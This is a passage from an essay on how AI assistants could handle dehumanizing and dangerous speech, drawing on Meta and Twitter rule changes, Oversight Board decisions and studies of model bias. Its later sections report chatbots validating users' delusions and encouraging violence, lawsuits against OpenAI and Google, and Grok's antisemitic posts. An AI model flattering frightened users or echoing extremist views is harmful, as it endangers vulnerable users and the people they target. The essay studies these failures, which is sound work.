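Moving a comparison from one category to another can also change whether a post breaks the rule. Meta protects migrants and refugees only from attacks in its most severe tier, and insults are in the second tier. So a post that calls immigrants dirty, without mentioning race or nationality, no longer seems to break the rule. Meta also deleted part of its justification for the rule, a sentence saying that hate speech may in some cases promote offline violence.

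Meta still bans calling people mentally ill because of a protected characteristic, but it now makes an exception for gender and sexual orientation, citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality". It also now lets users argue for excluding people from bathrooms, sports and certain schools on the basis of sex or gender, and for limiting military, police and teaching jobs by gender.

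The exceptions for bathrooms and sports remove a test based on viewpoint. Under the old public rules, even a polite argument for limiting girls' races to those born female could count as a call for exclusion. The practical change was smaller than it looked, because Meta's unpublished guidance already allowed such arguments about sports, and allowed them about bathrooms if a specialist team approved.

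The exception for mental illness is harder to defend as neutral because it treats groups unequally. Users may now call gay people mentally ill but may not say the same of Catholics, even though some atheists have long described religious belief as a delusion. Meta already allowed attacks on ideas as opposed to people, so critics of homosexuality or Catholicism could make their case without the insult.

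### The Oversight Board's response

The Oversight Board published its first decisions under Meta's new rules in April 2025. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had not said what human rights review, if any, it had carried out. Meta replied in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* that it had assessed the risks beforehand.

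Meta's rule change did not alter the outcome of any of the 11 cases. Two of them concerned videos, one of a transgender woman in a women's bathroom and the other of a transgender girl winning a race, with captions that described them as male. In the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), all the members agreed that the posts complied with the new rule, and a majority thought they had complied with the old one too. A minority thought the posts broke the old bans on calls for exclusion and on denying that a group exists. Meta had deleted the second of these bans. Whether misgendering is itself dehumanizing is part of a wider dispute over gender terms.

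The Board was stricter about how posts described immigrants. A majority told Meta to remove a German post that portrayed them as gang rapists and a Polish party's post that used a racist slur. Together, these decisions come close to separating arguments about policy from degrading descriptions of people. Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass* criticized the Board as too lenient, while the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accused it of having a limited and inconsistent view of free expression.

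The Board also asked Meta to delete the word "transgenderism", saying that a company's rules must be worded neutrally to be legitimate. Many transgender people reject the word because it implies that being transgender is an ideology. In March 2026 Meta was still "assessing feasibility", according to The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board’s warning*. The word was still in the rule that November.

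Even a detailed rule can leave much room for disagreement, as an Oversight Board decision from September 2026 shows. *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* concerned an apparently AI-generated video of a Scottish councillor saying that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women". The majority of the Board thought the video accused refugees as a group of sexual violence, which the rule forbids. Meta thought it referred only to some refugees. A minority read it as an attack on the councillor's supposed views, and so as political speech.

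The new wording's effect on Facebook is hard to determine. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments had quadrupled since 2025. Meta disputes a similar claim about antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. The company also began to rely more on users' reports in January 2025, so even a real increase might be due to weaker enforcement rather than the shorter list.

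### Lessons for assistants

Both companies based their rules on how a post describes people, and both changed them under pressure. Twitter gave up protecting political groups after its users objected. Meta loosened its rule just before Donald Trump returned to office, in a year when Zuckerberg was trying to repair relations with him, according to BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*. The timing doesn't prove a political motive, and Meta's complaint about over-enforcement may have been sincere. But an AI company that adopts this kind of test should expect arguments about which groups and comparisons it covers, often along familiar political lines.

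The ban on comparing races and religions to insects, animals and microbes has been much more stable than other parts of these rules. Meta kept it when it rewrote its policy, and Twitter kept adding groups to its own version until 2021. Most of the dispute was over political groups, objects, pronouns and claims of mental illness. An assistant's rule that started with the ban on these comparisons would cover the language most like the propaganda that preceded past atrocities, and would give partisans less to fight over.

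Meta's rewrite also combined two changes that a company could make separately. An AI company could let its assistant argue for single-sex sports, which would give one side less reason to complain about refusals. It could still stop the assistant from writing that transgender people are mentally ill, an insult that the argument doesn't need.

AI assistants lack a safeguard that Twitter had. In 2019 Twitter acted on a dehumanizing tweet only after someone reported it, and few people would report a friend for affectionately calling them a kitten. An assistant judges each request with no reader to complain and usually no human reviewer, so its makers have to identify harmless uses in advance. Meta's practice of publishing the old and new wording of its rules together would be worth copying, since it lets users check whether a change favours one side.

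## Who decides when the dehumanization label is itself disputed?

A ban on comparing people to insects and microbes leaves partisans less to argue about, but in several political disputes each side accuses the other of dehumanizing someone. In some of these disputes, both sides accept that the people in question are human but disagree about whether a phrase denies it. In others, they disagree about moral standing, meaning whether the being in question counts as a person. A description test can settle the first kind of disagreement, at least roughly, but not the second, because an assistant has to know who is a person before it can judge whether a text treats a person as something less.

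### Abortion

Opponents of abortion object to phrases such as "clump of cells" and "parasite". Their best argument is that a fetus is a living member of the human species, and that people who want to justify killing humans have often started by describing them as something else. Supporters of abortion rights reply that an early embryo can't think or feel, so "clump of cells" is accurate. They also accuse opponents of treating pregnant women as incubators whose wishes don't matter. Opponents answer that a duty to protect a child doesn't make a mother less human, any more than laws against neglect make a father less human.

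A company can't apply a description test to "clump of cells" without deciding whether a fetus is a person, which is what the two sides disagree about. The usual lists of protected characteristics include sex but not being unborn. An assistant that followed such a list would refuse to call women incubators but write that a fetus is a parasite, and an opponent of abortion could fairly complain that the list was biased. Protecting only those whose humanity nobody disputes would be worse, since that rule would have left out enslaved people, whose humanity slaveholders disputed.

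The most honest course is to state that the rule protects people from birth, and that this is the company's choice, not a finding. The assistant could then write the strongest case for either view of the fetus. It could also write that abortion is murder, because only humans commit murder, so the accusation doesn't dehumanize the people it is made against.

### Gender identity

Calling a transgender person "it", which Meta now permits, is one of the easier cases. Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* argues that it is hard to imagine more dehumanizing speech. Critics of gender identity can make their argument without the word, so an assistant can refuse to use it and still help with the argument.

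Calling a transgender woman "he" is a harder case. People who think sex is fixed at birth regard "he" as factual, and it is a word for human beings. Transgender people reply that it denies something about them that everyone else takes for granted. Kelman's account partly supports them, because it treats denying a person's identity as part of dehumanization. But under a rule limited to language that describes people as less than human, "he" doesn't qualify, though it may be wrong for other reasons. The same goes for another post that Meta's guidance allows, which says that God created two genders. That statement denies that a category exists without denying that the people who claim it are human.

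Some women make a similar complaint about "birthing people" and "people with a cervix", which they say reduce women to their organs. *Twitter Implementing European-Style Hate Speech Bans* (Shackford, 2018) quotes Twitter's 2018 draft rule, which listed "reducing groups to their genitalia" as an example of dehumanization, so the complaint has some basis. Defenders reply that a leaflet about cancer screening uses "people with a cervix" to tell readers who needs the test, including transgender men. That seems right for a leaflet, but a writer who insisted on such phrases only for women would be more suspicious.

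Some gay people call heterosexuals "breeders", a word that likens people to livestock. If an assistant wouldn't call immigrants breeders to sneer at their birth rate, it shouldn't use the word to sneer at straight couples either.

### Migrants

Critics of the word "illegals" say it reduces people to an offence. Its defenders say it names something people did, as "criminals" does. Benesch has probably made the best argument for the defenders, though she was not discussing this word. In remarks quoted in NewsBusters' *Trump's Name 'a Threat?'* (2018), she said that calling a whole group thieves or corrupt is not dehumanizing, since "corruption is a specialty of humans". Breaking immigration law is too, so "illegals" is at most demeaning, and a rule against dehumanization alone would allow it.

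*Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) found that models often mistook the word "illegals" for dehumanizing language. Claude, for example, applied the dehumanization label to a post complaining that struggling taxpayers got nothing while "illegals and refugees" got $350 million. The dataset classed the post as a milder form of hate, but the post's main point is about public spending. A description test should not flag such arguments.

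Water metaphors need closer reading. The Dangerous Speech Project cites Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who said that without a border fence Israel would face terrorist attacks and "the worst thing: a flood of illegal infiltrators from Africa". The statement is alarming because it ranks migrants above terrorists as a threat, and it would have been nearly as alarming with "a large number" in place of "a flood". Donald Trump once tweeted that Democrats wanted illegal immigrants "to pour into and infest our Country". Any crowd can pour into a place, but "infest" makes little sense unless the reader thinks of pests. A rule that counts a comparison only when the text depends on it would allow "pour" and refuse "infest". Neither side would like both results, but the test produces an answer because nobody in this dispute denies that migrants are people.

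### Zionists, fascists and vermin

People disagree about whom the word "Zionist" refers to, and each side is right about some texts. Those who use it as a political term point out that many Christians are Zionists and some Jews are not, and that treating the word as ethnic would shield Israel from criticism. Others reply that many Jews see attachment to Israel as part of being Jewish, and that old accusations against Jews now circulate with "Zionists" substituted for "Jews".

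The distinction matters because most hate rules protect religion and ethnicity but not political belief. Such a rule covers "Zionists are vermin" if "Zionists" means Jews, but not if it means supporters of a political movement. A rule that also covered political groups would let an assistant refuse the sentence without deciding which meaning was intended. The assistant would still have to work that out from the rest of the text for "Zionists control the banks", which accuses people of a conspiracy rather than presenting them as less than human.

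Conservatives who object to "fascist" argue that the word marks people as legitimate targets, since most of us grow up believing that it was right to fight fascists. People who use it reply that some politicians really are fascists and that voters need to hear it. Fascists are human, so a description test allows the word. The two sides still disagree about whether the accusation is true and how frightened people might react to it, and warnings, true or false, raise the same difficulty. "Vermin" is different because it adds only the idea of extermination to the accusation.

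### Is the framework biased against the right?

The present-day politicians in the Dangerous Speech Project's guide are mostly on the right: Trump, Viktor Orbán, Netanyahu and Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro. The project's website also has tags for Trump, white supremacy and male supremacy, but none for a left-wing politician or movement.

NewsBusters, a conservative media-monitoring site, attacked Twitter in 2018 for relying on "liberal scholars". It reported that Benesch had given $2,475 to Barack Obama, John Kerry and the campaign group MoveOn.org, and that Kelman had given $285 to Obama and Elizabeth Warren. It also quoted a tweet in which Benesch said that the word "Trump" can imply a threat, but that it wasn't hate speech.

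The donations are some evidence of the two scholars' politics, but they don't show whether the definition is sound. Going by Benesch's remark about thieves, much of what right-wing politicians say about immigrants and crime would fall outside it. Shackford, a libertarian critic of Twitter's rule, thought it odd to use her group's work to justify suppressing tweets. He noted that she had co-written an article against online mobs that shame people, even for openly racist remarks.

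The guide's historical examples also include left-wing propaganda. One Khmer Rouge slogan was "What is infected must be cut; what is rotten must be removed." A Bolshevik leader told party organizers to "beat down the kulak agent wherever he raises his head", referring to peasants who owned land and resisted collectivization. These examples only partly answer the complaint, because hardly any politician today defends either regime. But they show that such propaganda can fit the pattern, and that its target can be a class.

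A skewed choice of examples would do more harm if it had shaped the hallmarks. Researchers who mostly collect nationalist speech will notice claims about purity and attacks on women, and may overlook patterns more typical of revolutionaries, such as the claim that a class lives by robbing everyone else. The Project says its list isn't exhaustive. Counting the politicians it cites can't show whether the choice was skewed, because right-wing leaders may have used this language more at the time, or the writers may have looked harder for it on that side. A company that borrows the test should gather its own examples from left and right, preferably with help from people who distrust the framework, and publish how it would classify them.

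### Do partisans judge the same words differently?

*Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024), a survey experiment, found substantial agreement between Democrats and Republicans about the hate speech that platforms should remove, though one might expect Democrats to favour censoring speech against minorities and Republicans speech against white people. Both parties wanted more removal as the language became more harmful. Democrats were more willing to censor dehumanizing language, but the gap was smaller than the researchers had expected, according to PsyPost's *Democrats and Republicans may agree more on hate speech than you think*. It made little difference whether the speaker was a private citizen, a professor or an elected official. Yet each party wrongly believed that the other disagreed.

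People can agree about which posts are worse and still disagree about how bad a post must be to justify removing it. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* reports that the probability of wanting to remove a false headline was 0.69 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans. Republicans were also more than twice as likely to see removal as censorship. The study covered false headlines, not hate speech, but the result suggests that Republicans may find a rule too strict even when they agree with the judgements behind it.

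Political allegiance also affects some judgements. *Justifying Antisemitism* found that liberals disliked unjustified antisemitic remarks more than conservatives did, but tolerated such remarks when they came with certain justifications. The researchers attribute this partly to political alliances. *Double Standards and Moral Misperceptions Among Political Partisans* (Buterbaugh, Ng and Gawronski, 2026), a study of 455 people, found that members of each party thought the other party was more spiteful and more supportive of partisan violence. Double standards did not appear on the study's other measures.

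Accusations of dehumanization are prone to exaggeration. Landry, Schooler and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reducing Explicit Blatant Dehumanization by Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions* that American partisans greatly overestimate how much the other side dehumanizes them. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a cycle in which these misperceptions shape people's own attitudes. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* describes experiments in which accurate figures about the other party reduced both dehumanization and support for partisan violence.

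A company should therefore be careful about judging whether its rule is fair by counting complaints, because users on both sides will see more dehumanization of their own group than exists. When an assistant declines a draft, it would do better to name the phrase it won't write than to tell users they are dehumanizing someone.

### How evenly do models detect dehumanization?

Even a rule that both parties accepted could produce uneven refusals if a model recognized abuse of some groups more readily than others. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested this with 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful. They filled each one with the names of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants, and asked four models from Chinese companies whether the result was hate speech. For each group they calculated:

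excess miss rate = share of hateful templates missed for the group − average share missed for the other six

All four models were more than 95% accurate overall, but the excess miss rate for hate speech against women was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek. Both models classified "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as hate speech, but not the same sentence about women. Their explanations tended to describe hostility to women as personal dislike.

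Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't significantly narrow the gap. The definition didn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 statements it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list.

These results concern hate speech in general, and a narrower rule would change some verdicts. Disdain isn't dehumanization, so under a description test an assistant could write the sentence about either group. The benchmark also labels as hateful the claim that allowing more immigrants into government will ruin the country. Hy4 classified it as legitimate political commentary, which is the correct verdict under a description test.

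Other recent studies find different patterns. All eight models in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) were best at separating hateful from harmless text when the target was LGBTQ+ people or Christians, and worst when it was women or black people. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that Perspective, Google's filter for toxic comments, correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also 508 harmless ones, so about 85% of those flags were wrong. Detectors in the study wrongly flagged a text that began "Gay people are awesome". *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial filters also tend to flag reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech.

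Saffari and colleagues tested four models on 906 dehumanizing posts and 906 posts containing other kinds of hate. When only blatant cases counted as dehumanization, Claude 3.7 Sonnet told the two apart with 78% accuracy. When subtle cases counted as well, its accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. The other models reached at most 68%. Mistral's model often missed dehumanization of refugees and South Asians, and wrongly labeled other abuse of gay men, Chinese people and transgender people as dehumanizing. Claude missed dehumanization more often when the targets were lesbians or immigrants.

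These models are now old and newer ones may do better, but the large drop in performance on subtle cases is another reason to limit a rule to blatant ones. The errors don't consistently favour the left or the right, since the same model might under-detect abuse of immigrants and over-detect abuse of gay men.

### Lists, swaps and panels

A company could try to reduce disputes by publishing a closed list of forbidden comparisons, such as comparing people to vermin, microbes or cancer. Users of any party could read the list in advance, and moderators couldn't stretch it to cover arguments they disliked. The main objection, which the Dangerous Speech Project shares, is that lists miss context. When Saffari and colleagues tested a vermin measure devised by Mendelsohn and colleagues, it separated dehumanization from other hate with only 55% accuracy. But that measure captures only similarity to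 words such as "rat". A language model can judge whether a text equates people with rats, so a list of comparisons is more practical than a list of words. The list would still need an entry for implied comparisons, such as saying that people "infest" a place.

Researchers can check whether a model applies such a list evenly by swapping the target group in otherwise identical prompts, such as "Muslims" for "Christians". In Wang and Song's study, changing the group altered the verdict on 10.5% of hateful templates for one model, Hy4, but only 0.9% for another, MiniMax, so uneven treatment isn't inevitable.

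Some language has no counterpart to swap in. Of the benchmark's 553 templates about particular groups, 132 didn't work for all seven groups, mostly because they involved slurs. The choice of counterpart can also settle the question in advance. Someone who thinks "Zionist" is a political term will swap it with "Palestinian nationalist", while someone who thinks it is ethnic will swap "Jew" with "Arab". A swap can't help with abortion, since no other group's standing is in dispute in the same way. Like other paired-prompt tests, swaps also don't detect when a rule burdens one side more, so a model that refused every water metaphor would pass even if most of the refusals fell on one side.

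Politically mixed panels could judge borderline phrases. The agreement Solomon and colleagues found suggests that such a panel would often reach a verdict. A sensible rule would be to refuse a phrase only if a majority on each political side considers it dehumanizing. "Migrants are vermin" would probably meet that standard, but calling a transgender woman "he" probably would not.

This procedure gives each side a veto, which is dangerous if one side already sees a minority as vermin. A panel of RTLM's listeners in 1994 might well have approved the word "cockroaches". A panel balanced only by party may also leave out the people who know best how an insult sounds. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) reports that when researchers gave models the personas of people inside or outside a target group, the models with outsider personas tended to miss implicit stereotypes, especially about women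 and LGBTQ people. A company would do better to keep the worst comparisons on its list permanently, with no panel able to remove them, and to ask a panel that includes members of the affected groups about the rest.

### Should the rule cover political groups?

A rule that leaves out political groups may protect one side more than the other, even though it lets users call both Republicans and Democrats vermin. Suppose people on the right direct their harshest language at immigrants and transgender people, while people on the left direct theirs at Trump voters, landlords and the police. A rule that covers nationality and gender identity but not politics, class or occupation would stop most of the right's insults and few of the left's. If the right mainly attacked socialists and "woke people" instead, the rule would leave the left unprotected too. A company could check its own records to see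 which pattern is closer to what users request.

Automated filters treat political groups differently from groups defined by race or sexual orientation. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, put 125 group names into the same hateful sentences and had seven systems score them for hatefulness from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation, 0.79 for race and 0.56 for ideology. OpenAI's moderation filter gave sentences about Christians 0.81 and the same sentences about "woke people" 0.42, while Mistral's filter gave "woke people" 0.94. Mistral's filter also gave positive sentences about white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members more than 0.99, as if mentioning them were itself hateful.

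Low scores for ideology aren't necessarily mistakes, since the usual definition of hate speech covers only protected characteristics. The history that justifies a rule against dehumanization suggests that the rule should cover more than that, because the kulaks were a class and the people the Khmer Rouge called "microbes" were largely political enemies. But Twitter users objected in 2018 that a rule covering political beliefs would protect neo-Nazis.

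A reasonable compromise is to protect every group, including political ones, from the few comparisons that suggest extermination, such as vermin and cancer. Protection from other comparisons, such as with objects, could be limited to groups defined by traits like race, religion and sex. "Bankers are leeches" would remain acceptable. Users could still call neo-Nazis murderous racists, which is more damaging than calling them vermin and, unlike that insult, can be supported with evidence.

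## Can dangerous-speech analysis be applied to a private conversation with an assistant?

A ban on calling groups vermin does not cover a calm, false report that a group is about to attack. To recognize the danger in such a report, a company would need Benesch's full analysis, which includes the speaker, audience, context and medium as well as the message. An assistant usually can't complete that analysis when a user wants text for other people, because it doesn't know who will read it. It can complete much more of the analysis when the user is the only audience.

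### What an assistant can know about each element

The assistant has more information about the message than about the other factors in the analysis, because it is reading or writing the text. It may still miss a phrase that has a violent meaning only in one town.

Who counts as the speaker depends on the request. If a user asks for a leaflet, the speaker will be whoever publishes it, and the assistant has only the user's word for who that is. If the user asks what the assistant thinks, the assistant is the speaker. In *Speech without a Speaker*, Bassini (2025) argues that AI output can count as speech even without a human speaker. The Dangerous Speech Project already accepts that a speaker need not be a person, since companies and governments can spread dangerous speech.

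The speaker's influence matters more, and the Project notes that a trusted friend can have a great deal of it. Some users treat an assistant as a trusted friend. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which flattering chatbots validated users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did, and users trusted those chatbots more.

Dangerous-speech analysis can apply to an audience of one person, because the Dangerous Speech Project suggests treating lone attackers as individual "audiences". In a private conversation, the user may reveal signs of susceptibility, such as fear, isolation or a recently bought gun, whereas the audience for a leaflet is unknown. These signs are weak evidence, since most frightened people never attack anyone.

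Dangerous-speech analysis requires local knowledge that a chat rarely supplies. An assistant may know a region's history, and if the user names a town, it may be able to search for recent news, but it won't know what people there are telling each other this week.

A private conversation seems to be a weak medium because it reaches so few people. The Project contrasts talk around a dinner table with a post on a popular Facebook page. But the Project also asks how often the audience hears a message and whether the audience has other credible sources. A user who talks to an assistant for hours every night may hear the same idea many times and trust nobody else.

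The same model also has separate conversations with a huge number of people. If it tends to agree with frightened users, it will do so in many of them, even though each reply has only one reader.

Dangerous speech requires a susceptible audience, so an assistant can't finish the analysis for most text that a user plans to publish. It can conclude only that the text would be dangerous if certain people read it.

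### A speech for a rally

Suppose a user says that two young men from his community died last month in fighting with a neighbouring ethnic group. He names the town and asks for a five-minute speech for Saturday's rally that includes the line "We will not be victims again."

The context is dangerous because recent violence makes more violence easier. The assistant may be able to confirm the deaths from news reports. The crowd will probably be grieving and afraid, which makes it susceptible, though the assistant can't tell whether anyone will be armed. The speaker could be a candidate, a cleric or the brother of someone who was killed, and any of them might have great influence. People at a rally can stir each other up, and they can spread the speech further with their phones.

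The other four elements therefore already suggest danger, and the assistant controls only the message. It can still help write the speech, because a community that has lost people has good reason to hold a rally, and a careful speech may be safer than what the user would write alone. The assistant can name the dead, demand arrests and police protection, and ask the crowd not to take revenge. It should not blame the whole neighbouring group or claim without evidence that the group is planning another attack.

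The user's own line is harder to judge. "We will not be victims again" would be ordinary campaign language in a peaceful town, but some listeners here might hear a call to strike first. Someone who knew the town could judge how likely that is, but an assistant can only guess. It could suggest "No family here should go through this again", explain why, and let the user decide.

Suppose another user asks for a speech for the same rally but doesn't mention the town or the deaths. The assistant would probably include the line without comment, even though the danger is the same. The user who explained the situation gets more scrutiny, and users who notice this will explain less.

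### A user who wants agreement

A second request involves no publication. Late at night, a user writes that the Muslim families on his street are planning an attack. He has seen them unloading boxes, and he wants the assistant to tell him he is right.

If the assistant agrees with a user that a group is about to attack, it becomes the speaker, and that claim is its message. Accusation in a mirror makes the same claim, although the user may sincerely believe it and want no violence. The user is the audience, and he has said he is afraid. His earlier messages supply some context, perhaps that he owns a gun or has stopped speaking to his family. The medium is a private conversation that is available all night and may be the only source he still trusts.

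The assistant can estimate all five elements here, and most of them suggest danger. Telling the user that his neighbours are preparing something could therefore be dangerous speech, although a rule against dehumanization and incitement would allow it.

Refusing to discuss the subject would also be a mistake, because the user might have seen a real threat. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) warn that bluntly shutting down questions about conspiracy theories may do nearly as much damage as endorsing the theories. They cite older research in which corrections entrenched false beliefs, but newer experiments give more reason to think that an assistant can usefully disagree.

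In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model told to argue for or against the theory. In the first experiment, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. Participants found the model more collaborative when it supported the theory, which helps explain why agreement can be persuasive.

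The model in that experiment was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, but the standard version was about as persuasive. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points. The model's arguments for a theory had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote. The main risk may therefore be to what users believe rather than what they publish. The researchers did not measure violence, and the participants were not already in a panic.

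*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments in more tense situations, the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to a model that challenged conspiracy theories about these events reduced belief in the theories, compared with reading a fact sheet or discussing something else.

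The assistant should therefore ask the user what he saw and point out that people unload boxes for many ordinary reasons. It should tell him not to confront anyone, and to call the police if he has seen a weapon or heard a threat. It should respond the same way to a Muslim user who fears the nationalists next door.

### What happens when chatbots agree

Some evidence suggests that chatbots have reinforced violent beliefs. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 33.3% and 17%.

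In one case, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her if he still wanted to. The reply comes close to dangerous speech as the Project defines it, because the target was a company's staff rather than one person. The 19 people are not typical users, so the percentages can't show how common such replies are.

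In *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), the same team later gave other models real conversation histories from 18 users and had another AI model score each new reply. On the histories chosen to test whether models would help with violence, the share of replies that did so ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning to 14.9% for Grok 4.20. On the histories chosen to test whether models would discourage violence, GPT-5.4 did so in 51% of replies and Claude Opus 4.7 in 16%. A good model wouldn't discourage violence in every reply, because not every message calls for a warning. But GPT-5.4 did so less often when it had more of the earlier conversation. More context can therefore make an assistant's response worse, although each set of histories about violence came from only four users.

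Lawsuits describe worse outcomes, but so far these are allegations. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025. His mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT taught him to trust nobody except ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). His own estate also sued, and Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* quotes a ChatGPT reply from that estate's complaint: "Your instincts are sharp, and your vigilance here is fully justified." The user in the second example wants this kind of agreement.

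In March 2026 Jonathan Gavalas's father sued Google, alleging that Gemini sent his son to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport before his son's suicide (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). According to the complaint, quoted in the Miami Herald, Gemini had convinced Jonathan that he had to lead a war to free it. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan his murder.

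Two lawsuits against OpenAI concern mass shootings. In one, the family of a man killed at Florida State University in April 2025 alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the accused gunman's delusions and advised him on when the campus would be busiest. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and encouraged nothing illegal (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). If OpenAI is right, the case concerns access to information rather than dangerous speech.

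Seven families filed the other suit after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's staff had flagged the attacker's account but did not alert the authorities, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for that. A company can therefore have context that its assistant lacks and still fail to act on it.

The reported allegations mostly concern harm to relatives or strangers, and none involves a chatbot turning a user against an ethnic or religious group. They support the idea that a trusted chatbot can influence an audience of one, but are only indirect evidence about group hatred.

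### When a chatbot posts in public

Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 were closer to the kind of speech the framework was designed for, because anyone could read Grok's replies on X. Grok praised Hitler and made generalizations about people with Jewish surnames, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*.

xAI traced the posts to an update late on July 7 that restored old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. Elon Musk also said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, xAI explained that the update made Grok draw on existing posts on X, including extremist ones.

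If xAI's explanation is right, Grok had the surrounding posts as context but copied their views instead of judging them. An assistant that adapts to its audience could make the same mistake in private by becoming more hostile as the user does.

Because Grok's posts were public, other people could see them and object. xAI began deleting the posts and said it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). xAI also froze Grok's public account but left private chat running. This was a sensible way to limit how many people saw the posts, but a private user who received similar replies would have had nobody else in the conversation to object to them.

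### Three ways to design the rule

A company could have its assistant judge only the text, ask about its purpose and audience, or assume the worst plausible use. The table shows how each design would probably handle the two requests.

| Design | Speech for the rally | Request for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the text alone | Writes it, unless it dehumanizes or urges an attack | May agree, since agreement needs no forbidden words |
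| Ask about purpose and audience | Writes it more cautiously after learning of the deaths | Asks what the user saw and what he plans to do |
| Assume the worst plausible use | Refuses | Refuses to discuss it |

Judging the text alone misses coded threats and frightening lies, and can lead an assistant to refuse harmless text. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) notes that whether a post containing a slur is harmful depends partly on its author's relationship to the group. Early software struggled even with open threats. The best system built in *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media* (Alshehri, Nagoudi and Abdul-Mageed, 2020) scored 59.6% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Today's models read much better, but they still can't tell from the text who the audience is. The advantage of judging only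 the text is that two users who want the same text should get the same answer, whoever they are.

An assistant that asks about purpose and audience would make fewer of these mistakes if users told the truth. But it can't check their answers, so a dishonest organizer could get the speech by saying it is for a play. The questions can also be intrusive. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) warns that estimating an audience's characteristics may require sensitive personal data, and advises systems not to infer protected traits unless necessary.

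The political risk is that similar requests would get different responses. Suppose two users ask for the same speech on immigration and crime, one for a Republican club and the other for a university debate. If the model predicts that the club's members are more likely to turn violent, it may soften or refuse the first speech and write the second. It could also soften or refuse a speech for a left-wing march if it associates such marches with riots. This unequal treatment would be hard to detect because each refusal would come with a plausible reason about the audience.

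A paired-prompt test could check for this by keeping the requested text the same and changing only the audience's politics. Some differences would be fair, because a crowd gathered a week after a massacre is more dangerous than a debating society. A company would need to decide in advance which facts may change a response, and these should include recent violence but not party membership.

An assistant that assumed the worst plausible use would miss fewer dangerous speeches than the alternatives, but it would refuse far too often, because almost any harsh speech could reach one reader who is ready to kill. It would refuse many true warnings from threatened minorities, along with much ordinary campaign material. It is also easier to imagine an attack after a speech about immigrants and crime than after one about tax rates, so whichever side talks more about immigration and crime would get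 more refusals.

An assistant should probably decide which political writing to refuse from the text alone, and use context to decide how to help. If a user mentions recent killings, the assistant can suggest calmer wording without refusing the speech. In a private conversation, it should not confirm that any group is about to attack unless there is good evidence. Some users will still lie about where a speech will be used, but the assistant won't have written one that calls people vermin or tells a crowd to attack.

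## What changes when an assistant writes propaganda for others to spread?

An assistant that tells a frightened user his neighbours are dangerous misleads one person, but a propagandist who wants the same claim as a leaflet hopes to reach thousands and can return for more versions. The assistant helps mainly by saving work. It can write dozens of texts in the time a human writer needs for one, produce them in languages the propagandist speaks badly, and reword a message for farmers, students or pensioners.

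Mass-producing propaganda used to require a large staff. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites Russia's Internet Research Agency, where 400 people published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its campaign around the 2016 US election. In KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, Ben Nimmo, who investigated such campaigns for OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI helps propagandists with volume and translation but doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting the text in front of people in a way that seems credible.

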